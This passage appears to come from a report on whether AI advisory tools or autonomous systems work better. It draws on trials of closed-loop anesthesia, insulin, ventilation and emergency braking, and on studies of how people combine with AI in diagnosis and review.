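People follow some industrial and logistical advice very closely. In Sierra Leone, managers in five districts used a machine learning tool that recommended how much of each medicine to send to each health facility, though they could override it. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (2026) reports how far the actual quantities differed from the recommended ones in the second quarter of 2023, on a scale where zero means no difference. The average was 0.000 in Tonkolili district, where managers followed the plan almost exactly, and at most 0.109 in the others.

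One possible reason is that these managers had to decide on quantities anyway, so accepting the recommendation probably saved them work. For Google's operators, every recommendation added work. If this explanation is right, advisory tools should sell best where they finish a task that someone would otherwise do by hand. Five districts over three months are too little evidence to establish that, and managers may follow a tool more closely during a study than they would later.

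Kesavan and Kushwaha noted in 2020 that most firms still allowed managers to override data-driven tools. But permission to override doesn't always mean that a person makes the decision. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues explain that at the online fashion retailer Zalando, algorithms price the vast majority of products while managers monitor the prices and can change them. They say that even traditional industries are increasingly adopting this arrangement. It keeps a person in charge of exceptions without paying anyone to approve every price. But managers may leave a price unchanged because they had no time to check it, as with the retailer's four forecasters.

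## The same task done by advice and by automatic action

To isolate the effect of autonomy, researchers would ideally give two groups the same software for the same task, letting it act by itself in one and showing its recommendations to a person in the other. Uptake figures from hospitals and factories can't isolate that effect, because prescribing an antibiotic and cooling a data center differ in much more than who carries out the recommendation. Trials with the ideal design seem to be rare. The medical trials below compare automatic control with people who get no recommendations, or advice with no advice. Cars come closer, since some only warn the driver of a collision while others also brake.

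Better control doesn't guarantee a better outcome. A machine may hold a patient's blood sugar closer to the target without the patient recovering any sooner. A machine that improves both control and recovery may still sell badly.

### Closed-loop anesthesia

In the CONCERT-CL trial, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 180 surgical patients at three Chinese hospitals to automatic or manual control of propofol. In both groups, a pump aimed for a chosen concentration of the drug in the patient's blood. The CONCERT-CL system chose that concentration for one group, and an anesthesiologist chose it for the other. Both tried to keep the bispectral index, a number calculated from the patient's brain waves, between 40 and 60, which counts as adequate anesthesia. The main measure was a "global score":

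global score = (typical error + wobble) ÷ share of time between 40 and 60

The error is the gap between the index and its target, as a percentage of the target. Wobble is how much that error varies within one patient. Lower scores are better, and the automatic group averaged 22.2, compared with 27.2 for the manual group (p = 0.009). The index was in range 84.1% of the time under automatic control and 79.9% under manual control. Over 200 minutes of anesthesia, close to the average in the trial, that is about eight more minutes in range under automatic control.

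The patients don't seem to have benefited from the extra precision. Both groups received similar amounts of propofol, and in both, doctors could remove the breathing tube about nine minutes after stopping the drugs. The trial was too small to detect a difference in rare harms.

The system adjusted the propofol 31.6 times an hour, while the anesthesiologists adjusted it 6.8 times. Liu and colleagues say nobody could make that many changes by hand, and they expect automation to leave anesthesiologists more time to monitor the patient in other ways. An advisory version that recommended every change would need approval about every two minutes. But the anesthesiologists in the manual group saw only the index and no recommendations, so the trial doesn't show how much of the gap advice would have closed. A version that recommended only the larger changes might have closed most of it.

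Evidence on sales is poor. In *Automation and Anesthesia*, Ready (2015) reports that an American anesthesiologist said closed-loop systems handled about 70% of sedation procedures in Europe. That seems much too high. He may have been thinking of pumps that hold a drug concentration the anesthesiologist has chosen. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* (Mahmoud and Mason, 2018) describes those pumps as routine in many countries outside the United States.

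### Advice on ventilators and fluids

Software for breathing machines often consists of simple rules, such as "if the patient's oxygen saturation falls below 88%, increase the oxygen supply by 10%." *Development and implementation of explicit computerized protocols for mechanical ventilation in children* (Jouvet, Hernert and Wysocki, 2011) reports that developers usually use such rules as advice first, then let some of them act automatically after extensive testing, much as refineries do with their optimizers.

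Automatic control of oxygen is good at staying on target. *Closed-loop oxygen control for critically ill patients* (Mól, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 21 trials that compared it with adjustment by staff, nine of which had data that could be combined. Patients under automatic control spent about 25 percentage points more of their time in the prescribed range. Automatic control may also have reduced staff workload, though Mól and colleagues have little confidence in that result. As with propofol, staff in the manual groups weren't following a computer's recommendations.

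Clinicians can also follow ventilator advice closely. *Evaluation of decision support to wean patients from mechanical ventilation* (Vizcaychipi, Karbing and colleagues, 2024) tested a system called Beacon, which builds a mathematical model of each patient's lungs and circulation and recommends settings. Clinicians followed the advice within two hours on 88% of occasions, changed nothing on 9%, and moved at least one setting in the opposite direction on 3%. The advice also led them to change the oxygen setting more often, a median of 9.6 times a day compared with 4.5 in the group without advice. When a task needs only a few adjustments a day, an advisory tool can apparently prompt some of the extra attention that makes automatic control attractive.

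Patients in the advice group had 44 episodes of low oxygen, and those in the other group had 101. Both groups spent about the same time on the ventilator, and the difference in deaths (7 against 11) could easily be due to chance. The analysis included only 112 of the planned 274 patients, so the trial could have missed a real benefit.

The 88% isn't comparable with the 34.2% average uptake that Kouri and colleagues found. These patients were already connected to the system, and the staff had extensive training and a 24-hour hotline. A clinician who would have made the same change anyway also counted as following the advice. *A randomized control trial evaluating the advice of a physiological-model...* (Patel, Mumby and colleagues, 2024) tested the same product on patients with severe lung failure during the COVID-19 pandemic. Clinicians applied only about 60% of the advice, and it had no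 significant effect on the main outcome, the pressure used to inflate the lungs.

With the invented costs from the hospital example, autonomy's advantage over advice would be 3.60 per case if staff followed 60% of the recommendations, but only 1.78 if they followed 88%. A hospital where staff already follow the advice would gain little from automation unless it needed faster reactions or fewer staff.

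Some refusals are also correct. *A Pilot Study Assessing a Closed-Loop System for Goal-Directed Fluid Therapy* (Gricourt, Prin Derre and colleagues, 2022) examined software that can give fluids automatically during abdominal surgery. For safety, an anesthesiologist checked each dose first. The anesthesiologists accepted 165 of 205 proposed doses, or 80%. The researchers had wanted at least 95% agreement for nearly every patient, and they stopped the study after 19 patients because eight fell short.

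Of the 40 refusals, 26 came from bad measurements, for instance when the patient's heartbeat became irregular or the surgery disturbed the monitor. In the other 14, the anesthesiologist looked at valid data and disagreed. If the software had detected the bad measurements and made no recommendation, agreement would have been about 92%. Much of the anesthesiologist's value here was in noticing bad measurements, and engineers can probably automate part of that. The 14 real disagreements are harder to judge. Gricourt and colleagues note that doctors correctly predict whether a patient will respond to fluid only about half the time, so the software may have been right in some of them.

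Earlier studies had let this kind of system act alone. According to Gricourt and colleagues, it kept blood flow steadier but didn't reduce complications or shorten hospital stays.

### Insulin on hospital wards

Automatic insulin delivery has produced one of the largest improvements in blood sugar control. Boughton, Bally and colleagues (2019), in *Fully closed-loop insulin delivery in inpatients receiving nutritional support*, studied 43 hospital patients in Britain and Switzerland who were fed through a tube or a vein, which makes blood sugar hard to manage. Blood sugar was in the target range 68.4% of the time with the automatic system, compared with 36.4% with the usual injections. Neither group had severe low blood sugar.

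Usual care didn't include dosing software like GRIP, the program from Groningen that tells a nurse what rate to set. The staff also couldn't see the readings from the glucose sensors that the control patients wore. The 32-point gap therefore reflects both better information and automatic action. To separate the two effects, researchers could give nurses the same sensor readings and the algorithm's recommendations. The algorithm set a new rate every 12 minutes, which would mean 120 recommendations a day for each patient. A practical advisory version would have to update much less often and would probably lose some of the benefit.

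The trial was too small and too short to show whether better glucose control prevented infections or deaths, and Boughton and colleagues call for studies of those outcomes. It is also weak evidence about sales, because it used a research setup with a tablet computer cabled to a glucose receiver. The commercial hospital device that Amrein and colleagues studied still requires a nurse to confirm each rate. Automatic delivery has a clearer market at home, where people with diabetes can buy hybrid closed-loop pumps. Without one, they would have to make every adjustment themselves, including at night, whereas hospitals already have nurses on duty.

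### Warning the driver or braking the car

A forward-collision warning tells the driver that a crash is imminent. Automatic emergency braking normally includes the same warning, but it also applies the brakes if the driver doesn't respond in time, as IIHS's *Better detection of large trucks, motorcycles would improve front crash prevention* (2023) explains. IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, is an American research group that car insurers fund. Comparing the two systems shows how adding automatic action to advice affects crashes and injuries, not just how well a machine holds a target.

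For IIHS's *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016), Jessica Cicchino compared cars that had these systems as optional equipment with the same models without them, using police reports from 22 states. After an update with more data, the estimates were:

| | Fewer rear-end crashes | Fewer rear-end crashes with injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 27% | 20% |
| Warning and automatic braking | 50% | 56% |

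For every 100 rear-end crashes in cars with neither system, about 73 would still happen with a warning alone and 50 with automatic braking as well. Automatic braking therefore prevented nearly a third of the crashes that the warning alone did not. A larger study by a partnership of carmakers and the US government found a wider gap, with reductions of 16% with a warning and 49% with braking (Autoblog, *Automatic emergency braking prevents rear end crashes two studies*, 2022).

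People who pay extra for safety equipment may drive differently from other people in ways that Cicchino's adjustments for where owners kept their cars and for some of the drivers' characteristics didn't capture. Many of the cars also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car in front and could account for some of the benefit. Still, only a large bias would explain a gap that appears in both studies.

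Large trucks are an exception. IIHS's *Study shows front crash prevention works for large trucks too* (2020) covers about 2,000 crashes at 62 trucking companies. Trucks with only a warning had 44% fewer rear-end crashes, and those with automatic braking had 41% fewer. The author, Eric Teoh, suggests that truck drivers may respond differently from car drivers, or that the companies may have bought different systems. All the data came from a video-based safety program, so the drivers presumably knew that their employers could review a crash. Trained people with a strong reason to heed a warning may get most of the benefit of automatic action from advice alone.

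The spread of automatic braking is better evidence of what regulators, insurers and carmakers wanted than of whether drivers preferred it to warnings or would have paid for it. In early 2016 most carmakers still sold front crash prevention as an option. Twenty companies with 99% of the American market then agreed with IIHS and the federal road safety agency to make automatic braking standard on nearly all new cars by September 2022. The European Union had required it on most new heavy trucks since 2013. Still, drivers can be quick to reject warnings they find annoying. According to a headline in IIHS's *Crashes avoided* (2016), most Honda owners turned off a different warning, for drifting out of a lane.

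### Why hospitals didn't buy Sedasys

Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys machine sedated healthy adults with propofol during a colonoscopy or an upper endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera down the throat. Under American labeling, only people trained in general anesthesia may give propofol, but Sedasys let a gastroenterologist's own team give it. The market looked large, as Johnson & Johnson's *FDA Grants Premarket Approval (PMA) For The SEDASYS® System For Healthy Patients* (2013) put the number of American candidates for these procedures at 15 million.

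According to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), a clinician entered a dose rate and Sedasys delivered the drug while monitoring the patient's oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure. It also tested whether the patient was awake enough to squeeze a handset on request. If breathing or oxygen began to drop, Sedasys paused the drug and later resumed at a lower rate, and if the problem became serious, it stopped until a clinician restarted it. It could not raise the dose by itself, so its autonomy was tightly limited.

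In a trial of 1,000 patients, those sedated by Sedasys during colonoscopies had much less low oxygen than those who got the usual sedation, and they recovered in an average of 2.7 minutes instead of 6.3. In upper endoscopies, the difference in oxygen wasn't statistically significant. Doctors were more satisfied with Sedasys in both procedures. But the usual sedation used a different, slower drug combination, so some of these advantages probably came from propofol rather than the machine. Twelve of the 496 Sedasys patients became more deeply sedated than intended, compared with 5 of the 504 others.

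The American Society of Anesthesiologists, whose members stood to lose work, opposed the device. It told the FDA that safety data were lacking and supported the agency's rejection of the machine in 2010, according to *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* (Becker's ASC). Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) adds that the society eventually backed down once Sedasys was limited to routine procedures. The society had a financial interest, but the FDA shared its concern about deep sedation. When the agency approved Sedasys in 2013, it required an anesthesia professional to be available on site and barred the team member monitoring the sedation from taking part in the procedure. With these requirements, a hospital that had hoped to save on staff would have saved less than it expected.

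The hospitals that paid for Sedasys also usually didn't receive the savings. *The Sinking of Sedasys*, an article from AORN, an association of operating-room nurses, gives the cost per patient as $150 to $200 with the machine and $600 to $2,000 with an anesthesia professional. The professional usually billed separately, while the hospital had to pay for Sedasys out of a fixed fee for the whole procedure. Suppose the professional would have billed an insurer $800 and the machine costs $150 to use. Switching to Sedasys saves $650 overall, but the insurer saves $800 and the hospital pays $150 more. The machine itself could cost up to $200,000.

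Hospitals had other reasons to hesitate. The FDA's approval covered only fairly healthy patients. Loma Linda University Medical Center in California first used Sedasys for every colonoscopy patient who qualified, then only for those who were hard to sedate in other ways, because the disposable parts cost extra and setup took longer. A manager of anesthesia services told AORN he suspected hospitals were afraid of lawsuits, though he had an interest in keeping anesthesia staff. Mahmoud and Mason blame the design. Sedasys could only lighten sedation, its dosing schedule was too slow for a busy endoscopy unit, and its approval didn't allow the deep sedation many patients and doctors wanted. Johnson & Johnson, which was restructuring its device business, withdrew the machine in 2016.

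Virginia Mason, a Seattle hospital and early customer, had the opposite experience. It used Sedasys in more than 8,000 procedures and reported greater efficiency and happier patients. It paid the company about $50 per case and didn't have to buy the machines. It had also been short of anesthesiologists, so they didn't see the device as a threat. Otto Lin, a doctor there, told Ready that the hospital probably couldn't have adopted it over their objections.

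Sedasys's failure doesn't show that hospitals preferred advice. Their alternatives were a nurse giving older drugs or an anesthesia professional giving propofol, and neither involved an advisory tool. Sedasys failed mainly because it could do too little on its own and because the hospitals that paid for it didn't receive most of the savings.

### Whether office and diagnostic work is similar

The medical systems that controlled their targets well have several features in common. They measure often, make many small changes, and have something safe to do when a measurement fails, as these descriptions from Liu and colleagues, Boughton and colleagues and Jouvet and colleagues show:

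| Task | Measurement | Action | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propofol during surgery | Brain-wave index every 5 seconds | About 32 changes an hour | Keeps the drug target steady; the anesthesiologist can take over |
| Insulin on a ward | Continuous glucose sensor | New pump rate every 12 minutes | Stops insulin if glucose is low; returns to a preset rate after 30 minutes without readings |
| Reducing breathing support | Readings averaged over 2 minutes | Gradual changes in pressure | Stays within the ventilator's alarm limits; stops if data are missing |

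Frequent measurement limits the harm from small mistakes, because they show up in the next reading and the next action can correct them. Google's cooling system works in much the same way. Emergency braking instead makes one large change on rare occasions. Like the others, it acts quickly, and a person has no time to approve the action. Braking unnecessarily is also usually less dangerous than hitting the car in front.

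These features help a machine do the job well, but they don't create a market for it. Sedasys had constant monitoring and an obvious fallback, which was to stop the drug.

Most office work gives slower feedback. A flaw in a contract may go unnoticed until the parties disagree a year later, and a company can't recall a payment or an angry email as easily as a pump can lower its rate. Programming is probably the closest match, because automated tests can check a small change within minutes and programmers can restore the previous version. Even so, most of the firms in VentureBeat's survey that tested AI had seen something pass the tests and then fail in front of customers.

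Diagnosis is further from being automated. The software judges each scan once, and if it misses a tumor, the next scan can't correct the mistake unless the same patient returns. The software can still have a cautious fallback, such as referring the patient to a specialist, as autonomous eye screening does. But referring too many people adds to the work that the buyer wanted to reduce.

Vendors can add the missing features to some office tasks. An agent could hold each email for ten minutes before sending it, or approve refunds only up to $50 and pass larger ones to a person. For work that can't be broken up in this way, the trials of pumps and ventilators are weak evidence for autonomy, because much of the machines' advantage came from correcting themselves many times an hour. A company would want an agent for such work mainly to save labor. Advice should be more competitive here, since waiting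 an hour for someone to approve a contract does far less harm than waiting an hour to correct a patient's oxygen.

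## Whether human review improves the decision

Office work often leaves time for a person to check each recommendation, but the check is worth paying for only if it improves the decision. The hospital example assumed a reviewer who caught half of the program's errors and never rejected a good recommendation, but real reviewers do reject good ones. In experiments where the AI is better at the task than the person, the two together usually do worse than the AI alone.

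### Experts against formulas

In a 1954 book, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making predictions about people. In the clinical method, an expert forms a judgment from the facts of a case, such as test results and interview ratings, while in the statistical method a formula combines those facts. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* later gathered 136 comparisons of the two methods and found that the formula was almost always at least as accurate as the expert. According to Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the expert was more accurate in no more than 5% of the studies.

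Formulas often beat experts by only a small margin. Grove, Zald and colleagues found in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average and substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies, depending on the analysis. But even a formula that only matches an expert's accuracy is much cheaper to use.

These studies compare a person's judgment with a formula's output. The user of an advisory tool sees the formula's answer before deciding, and in principle could do better than either the person or the formula alone by overriding the formula only when it is wrong.

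### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so nearly all were advisory tools. The results are in Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

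People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options (−0.27). In tasks where they created something, such as a text or an image, people with AI did better than either did alone (0.19). That gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes inspiration with routine filling-in, so the person and the AI can each do the part they are good at.

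It mattered even more who was better at the task to begin with. When people outperformed the AI, adding the AI improved on both (g = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One group of researchers found both patterns using the same experimental design and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
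| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People who are good at a task are probably better at judging when to trust the AI's answer. If so, advisory tools work best while people are still better than the AI at the task.

Comparing the combination with the better of the two is slightly unfair to the combination. The better one is chosen after the experiment, whereas a buyer may not know in advance which it will be. Random error also makes whichever one scores higher look slightly better than it is.

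Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the data. By October 2026 they had 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (g = −0.35, or −0.20 without outliers). The second estimate is much less certain because only 54 experiments had tested the AI by itself. Combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways too.

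### Doctors using language models

The pattern also appears in trials that gave doctors written cases. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) is the source for the first three rows, and *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) is the source for the last.

| Trial | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
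| Diagnosis, GPT-4 (2024) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment decisions, GPT-4 (2025) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Difficult published cases, PaLM 2 (2025) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 set up to collaborate (2026) | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |

The first row comes from *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), in which doctors used an ordinary chatbot and hardly benefited from it. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring, but had the doctor and the AI assess each case separately before the AI wrote a comparison of their views. Doctors averaged 82% when they answered first and 85% when the AI answered first. This design raised the doctors nearly to the AI's level, and the remaining gap could be due to chance, but there is no sign that they improved on what the AI would have done alone.

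The AI was also open to influence. In a sample of cases where the AI answered first, its answer included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses only 3% of the time. When it saw the doctor's answer first, it included all three 48% of the time. A doctor who shares their diagnoses before getting the AI's second opinion may therefore partly be getting their own opinion back.

These models are now old, and stronger ones have widened the gap between AI and doctors working alone. In a 2026 study, OpenAI's o1, which has since been replaced, scored 89% on treatment decisions, compared with 34% for doctors. The study didn't test doctors and o1 working together. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible peer-reviewed studies of clinicians working with language models, and its estimates were too imprecise to support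 many firm conclusions. In the studies that also tested the AI alone, clinicians with AI didn't always do better than the AI.

Some doctors argue that human supervision of AI can make care worse. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) summarizes a JAMA article by Emanuel and colleagues, who think AI alone will probably soon outperform supervised AI at five kinds of medical thinking, including diagnosis and choosing tests. They make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors. Two of the article's four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care, and nearly all the evidence in it comes from written or simulated cases.

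### Why AI didn't help the radiologists

A large radiology experiment shows how good advice can fail to help. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. Each radiologist read X-rays under four conditions: with no other information, with an AI's estimate of how likely each disease was, with the patient's clinical history, and with both. The researchers scored the answers against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

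The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists in the study, but seeing its estimates didn't improve their accuracy on average, even though their answers moved 18% closer to the AI's. They also took about 4% longer. The estimates improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and reduced it when the AI was unsure. They also made uncertain radiologists more accurate, and made those who were already confident that the patient didn't have the disease less accurate. These effects roughly canceled out.

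Agarwal and colleagues trace the harm to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Suppose a patient belongs to a group in which half have a certain disease. The radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 60%. The AI detects the same shadow and also gives 60%. If the AI has found nothing new, the estimate should stay at 60%, but a radiologist who counts the shadow twice would raise it to 69%.

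Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the harm by itself. A radiologist who made only that mistake would adjust their answer in the right direction, but not far enough, and would still do better with the AI than without it. Double counting can push the answer too far, or even in the wrong direction.

If radiologists keep making these mistakes, the best arrangement would send most patients to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate. That would be bad for vendors of advisory software, but it wouldn't be full autonomy, because radiologists would still read many of the X-rays by themselves. The experiment used a 2019 algorithm that looked only at the image. A system that also read the clinical history might leave less for the radiologist to add.

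### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias leads people to accept wrong advice, and algorithm aversion leads them to reject correct advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial in Pakistan that tested for automation bias. In the trial, 44 doctors with 20 hours of training in using AI diagnosed six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower than the others after adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the drop on those cases was about 28 points.

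*When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, reports that only about 70% of the doctors consulted the AI, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. But every doctor had access to AI recommendations of some kind, so the trial doesn't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

Experience gives reviewers some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave readers a reason to trust the rest. When a suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and the most experienced readers' from 82.3% to 45.5%.

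Doctors may copy less from AI in real clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help and those of doctors who didn't. The researchers take this as evidence that doctors weren't adopting its content directly, but that would also be true if they had mostly ignored the chatbot.

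The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment made the opposite error, giving the AI too little weight. The researchers compare this to earlier findings on algorithm aversion, but dislike of AI doesn't seem to be the reason, since only 16% of those surveyed afterward thought it inaccurate. Fact-checkers showed a similar tendency in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), where they used several kinds of AI assistance to judge whether sentences were true. With every kind, they still got some sentences wrong that the AI had judged correctly. When the assistance was a debate, they were no more accurate than without help, and they may have ignored it.

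Warning people about one of these failures can make the other more likely. If a hospital tells its doctors to be more skeptical, they will probably reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

### When a reviewer is worth the cost

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) gives a formula for how often a person with AI advice will be right on a yes-or-no question:

share right = ha + h(1 − a)(1 − f) + (1 − h)at

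Here h is the share of cases the person would get right alone, and a is the same share for the AI. When the two disagree, the person follows the AI with probability t if it is right and f if it is wrong.

Suppose that in 1,000 cases the AI is right 900 times and the person alone would be right 750 times, and that their errors are unrelated. Both are right in 675 cases and both are wrong in 25. They disagree in the other 300, where the AI is right 225 times and the person 75 times. A reviewer can therefore correct at most 75 of the AI's errors and could wrongly overturn up to 225 of its correct answers.

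| Reviewer | Follows right advice (t) | Follows wrong advice (f) | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 900 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 825 |
| Slightly better than chance | 77% | 61% | 878 |
| Discerning | 95% | 40% | 934 |

A reviewer who can't tell right advice from wrong follows both equally often and does best by accepting everything, which makes the review pointless. A reviewer who can tell them apart better than chance still beats this AI only if they reject wrong advice more than three times as often as right advice.

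The rates in the third row come from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which found that people adopted an AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. The AI had low confidence on the questions tested and was usually wrong, so the rates may differ elsewhere. If they held here, the buyer would lose about 22 right decisions per 1,000 cases, and the review wouldn't be worth having even if it were free.

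The discerning reviewer adds about 34 correct decisions. If each review costs $3, the buyer pays $3,000 in total, or about $89 for each added correct decision. That is a low price for preventing a wrong diagnosis, but far too high for preventing a $20 refund to the wrong customer.

Improvements in the AI can make a good reviewer harmful. If the AI is right 98% of the time and the discerning reviewer hasn't changed, the reviewer corrects 9 of its errors but changes about 12 of its right answers to wrong ones. A company that upgrades its AI would therefore need to retest its reviewers.

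The formula's assumption that errors are unrelated also overstates how much the reviewer helps. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), people's errors become more like the model's when it assists them. *Beyond AI advice* examines a way to avoid this, in which a person decides without seeing the AI's answer and a second person breaks the tie if the two disagree. If people are right 75% of the time, this method gets 900 cases right, the same number as the AI alone. If they are right 80% of the time, it gets 928, but the buyer has to pay for a second person's opinion in about a quarter of the cases.

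### Where review still adds value

The best-supported reason to involve a person is that they may have information the AI lacks. In Agarwal's experiment, the clinical history, which the AI didn't have, brought radiologists' answers 4% closer to the experts' opinion. Planners' corrections to sales forecasts can help for the same reason. But a person can supply information without reviewing the whole decision. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) tried to predict human reviewers' scores on a ten-point scale. GPT-5-mini was off by an average of 1.87 points when asked for a score directly, and by about 0.70 after the researchers statistically adjusted its more detailed ratings. Adding human answers on two or three well-chosen aspects brought the error close to that of a full human review, which was below 0.50, so a buyer could get most of the benefit by paying for a few answers.

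The evidence on rare cases is thinner. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AI co-clinician beats GPT-5.4 in blind doctor tests* reports that experienced doctors still outperformed Google's system in simulations, especially at spotting critical warning signs and conducting physical examinations. But PaLM 2 beat doctors on difficult published cases, so a diagnosis that is hard for a doctor isn't necessarily hard for an AI. A person is probably more likely to help when the situation is new in some way, such as when a sensor is faulty. Someone or something still has to pick out those cases, and the methods tested in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* couldn't reliably identify where human judgment was better.

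Accuracy is the wrong measure when people disagree about what counts as a good decision. A radiologist who orders more follow-up tests will miss fewer diseases but alarm more healthy patients, and no experiment can show which balance is correct. A hospital could settle this once by choosing a threshold for the software to apply. That wouldn't work for a choice between a longer life and a more comfortable one, because patients want different things and somebody has to ask each of them.

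Human review also helps when errors are easy to see. Most of the anesthesiologists' refusals in the fluid study were due to bad measurements, which they could spot on the monitor. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. They are therefore likely to check least carefully where errors are hardest to find.

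Software can make some errors more visible. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained planted errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of its recommendation on each case, and they scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others. The ratings came from three other AI models, though, so a vendor could use the same signal to let an agent act alone when the rating is green and make it stop for a person when the rating is red.

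## Whether better usability can make advice competitive

Vendors can make advice easier to notice, check or carry out. In the hospital example, nurses use a larger share of the advice when it is easier to notice, which matters most when that share is low to begin with. Easier checking helps them catch more errors or spend less time looking for them, and easier execution reduces the effort of following a recommendation. Researchers have tested ways to make advice easier to notice far more than the other two changes, mostly in medicine.

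### Features of tools that worked

*Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto, Houlihan and Balas, 2005) reviewed 70 randomized trials of decision support tools, some of them paper-based, and checked each tool for 15 features. The tools significantly improved care in 68% of the trials. They were more likely to do so when a computer generated the advice, when it appeared automatically, when it came at the time and place of the decision, and when it recommended an action instead of only describing the patient's condition. Of the 32 tools with all four features, 30 significantly improved care.

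Later reviews only partly agree. *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 162 trials in a similar way. *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions* (Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues, 2018) instead collected 66 trials that directly compared two versions of a tool. In the table, "adherence" is the share of occasions when clinicians followed recommended practice.

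| Feature | Kawamoto and colleagues | Roshanov and colleagues | Van de Velde and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice appears without a request | 75% of such tools succeeded, and none of the others | No significant link | Adherence 22.2 points higher |
| Clinician must give a reason for refusing | Success rate 41 points higher | 11.2 times the odds of success | No real difference from requiring a response |
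| Advice appears inside the record or ordering system | Success rate 37 points higher | 0.37 times the odds | Not compared |
| Patients receive advice too | Some experimental support | 2.8 times the odds | Adherence 5.1 points higher |

The first two reviews compare different tools with one another, so a feature may seem to help when the cause is something else that good tools have in common. Roshanov and colleagues also criticize the 2005 review for testing 15 features when only 23 comparisons had found a tool unsuccessful. By their standard, it would have needed 460 studies. But their own estimate for required reasons is very imprecise. It implies that a tool with a 50% chance of success without this feature would have a 66% to 98% chance with it.

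Direct comparisons are better evidence of cause and effect. They support automatic delivery but not requiring a response. However, the 22.2-point figure for automatic delivery is the median of just three trials, and Van de Velde and colleagues have little confidence in it. They also found that these features made little or no difference to patients' health.

The disagreement about record systems is surprising, because putting advice in software that doctors already have open should save them effort. Roshanov and colleagues suspect that a prompt loses its effect when it appears among many others. Every vendor has a reason to put alerts in the record system, but if they are right, each new alert makes the rest less effective, and a hospital that buys a second advisory tool may get less from the first.

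Pilot studies can also make a tool look more effective than it is. In the review *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, 50 of 56 studies that tracked prescribing over time reported that alerts improved it, but only 8 of 13 randomized trials did. A hospital that compares its prescribing before and after installing a tool may credit the tool with improvements that would have happened anyway.

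### Requested and pushed advice

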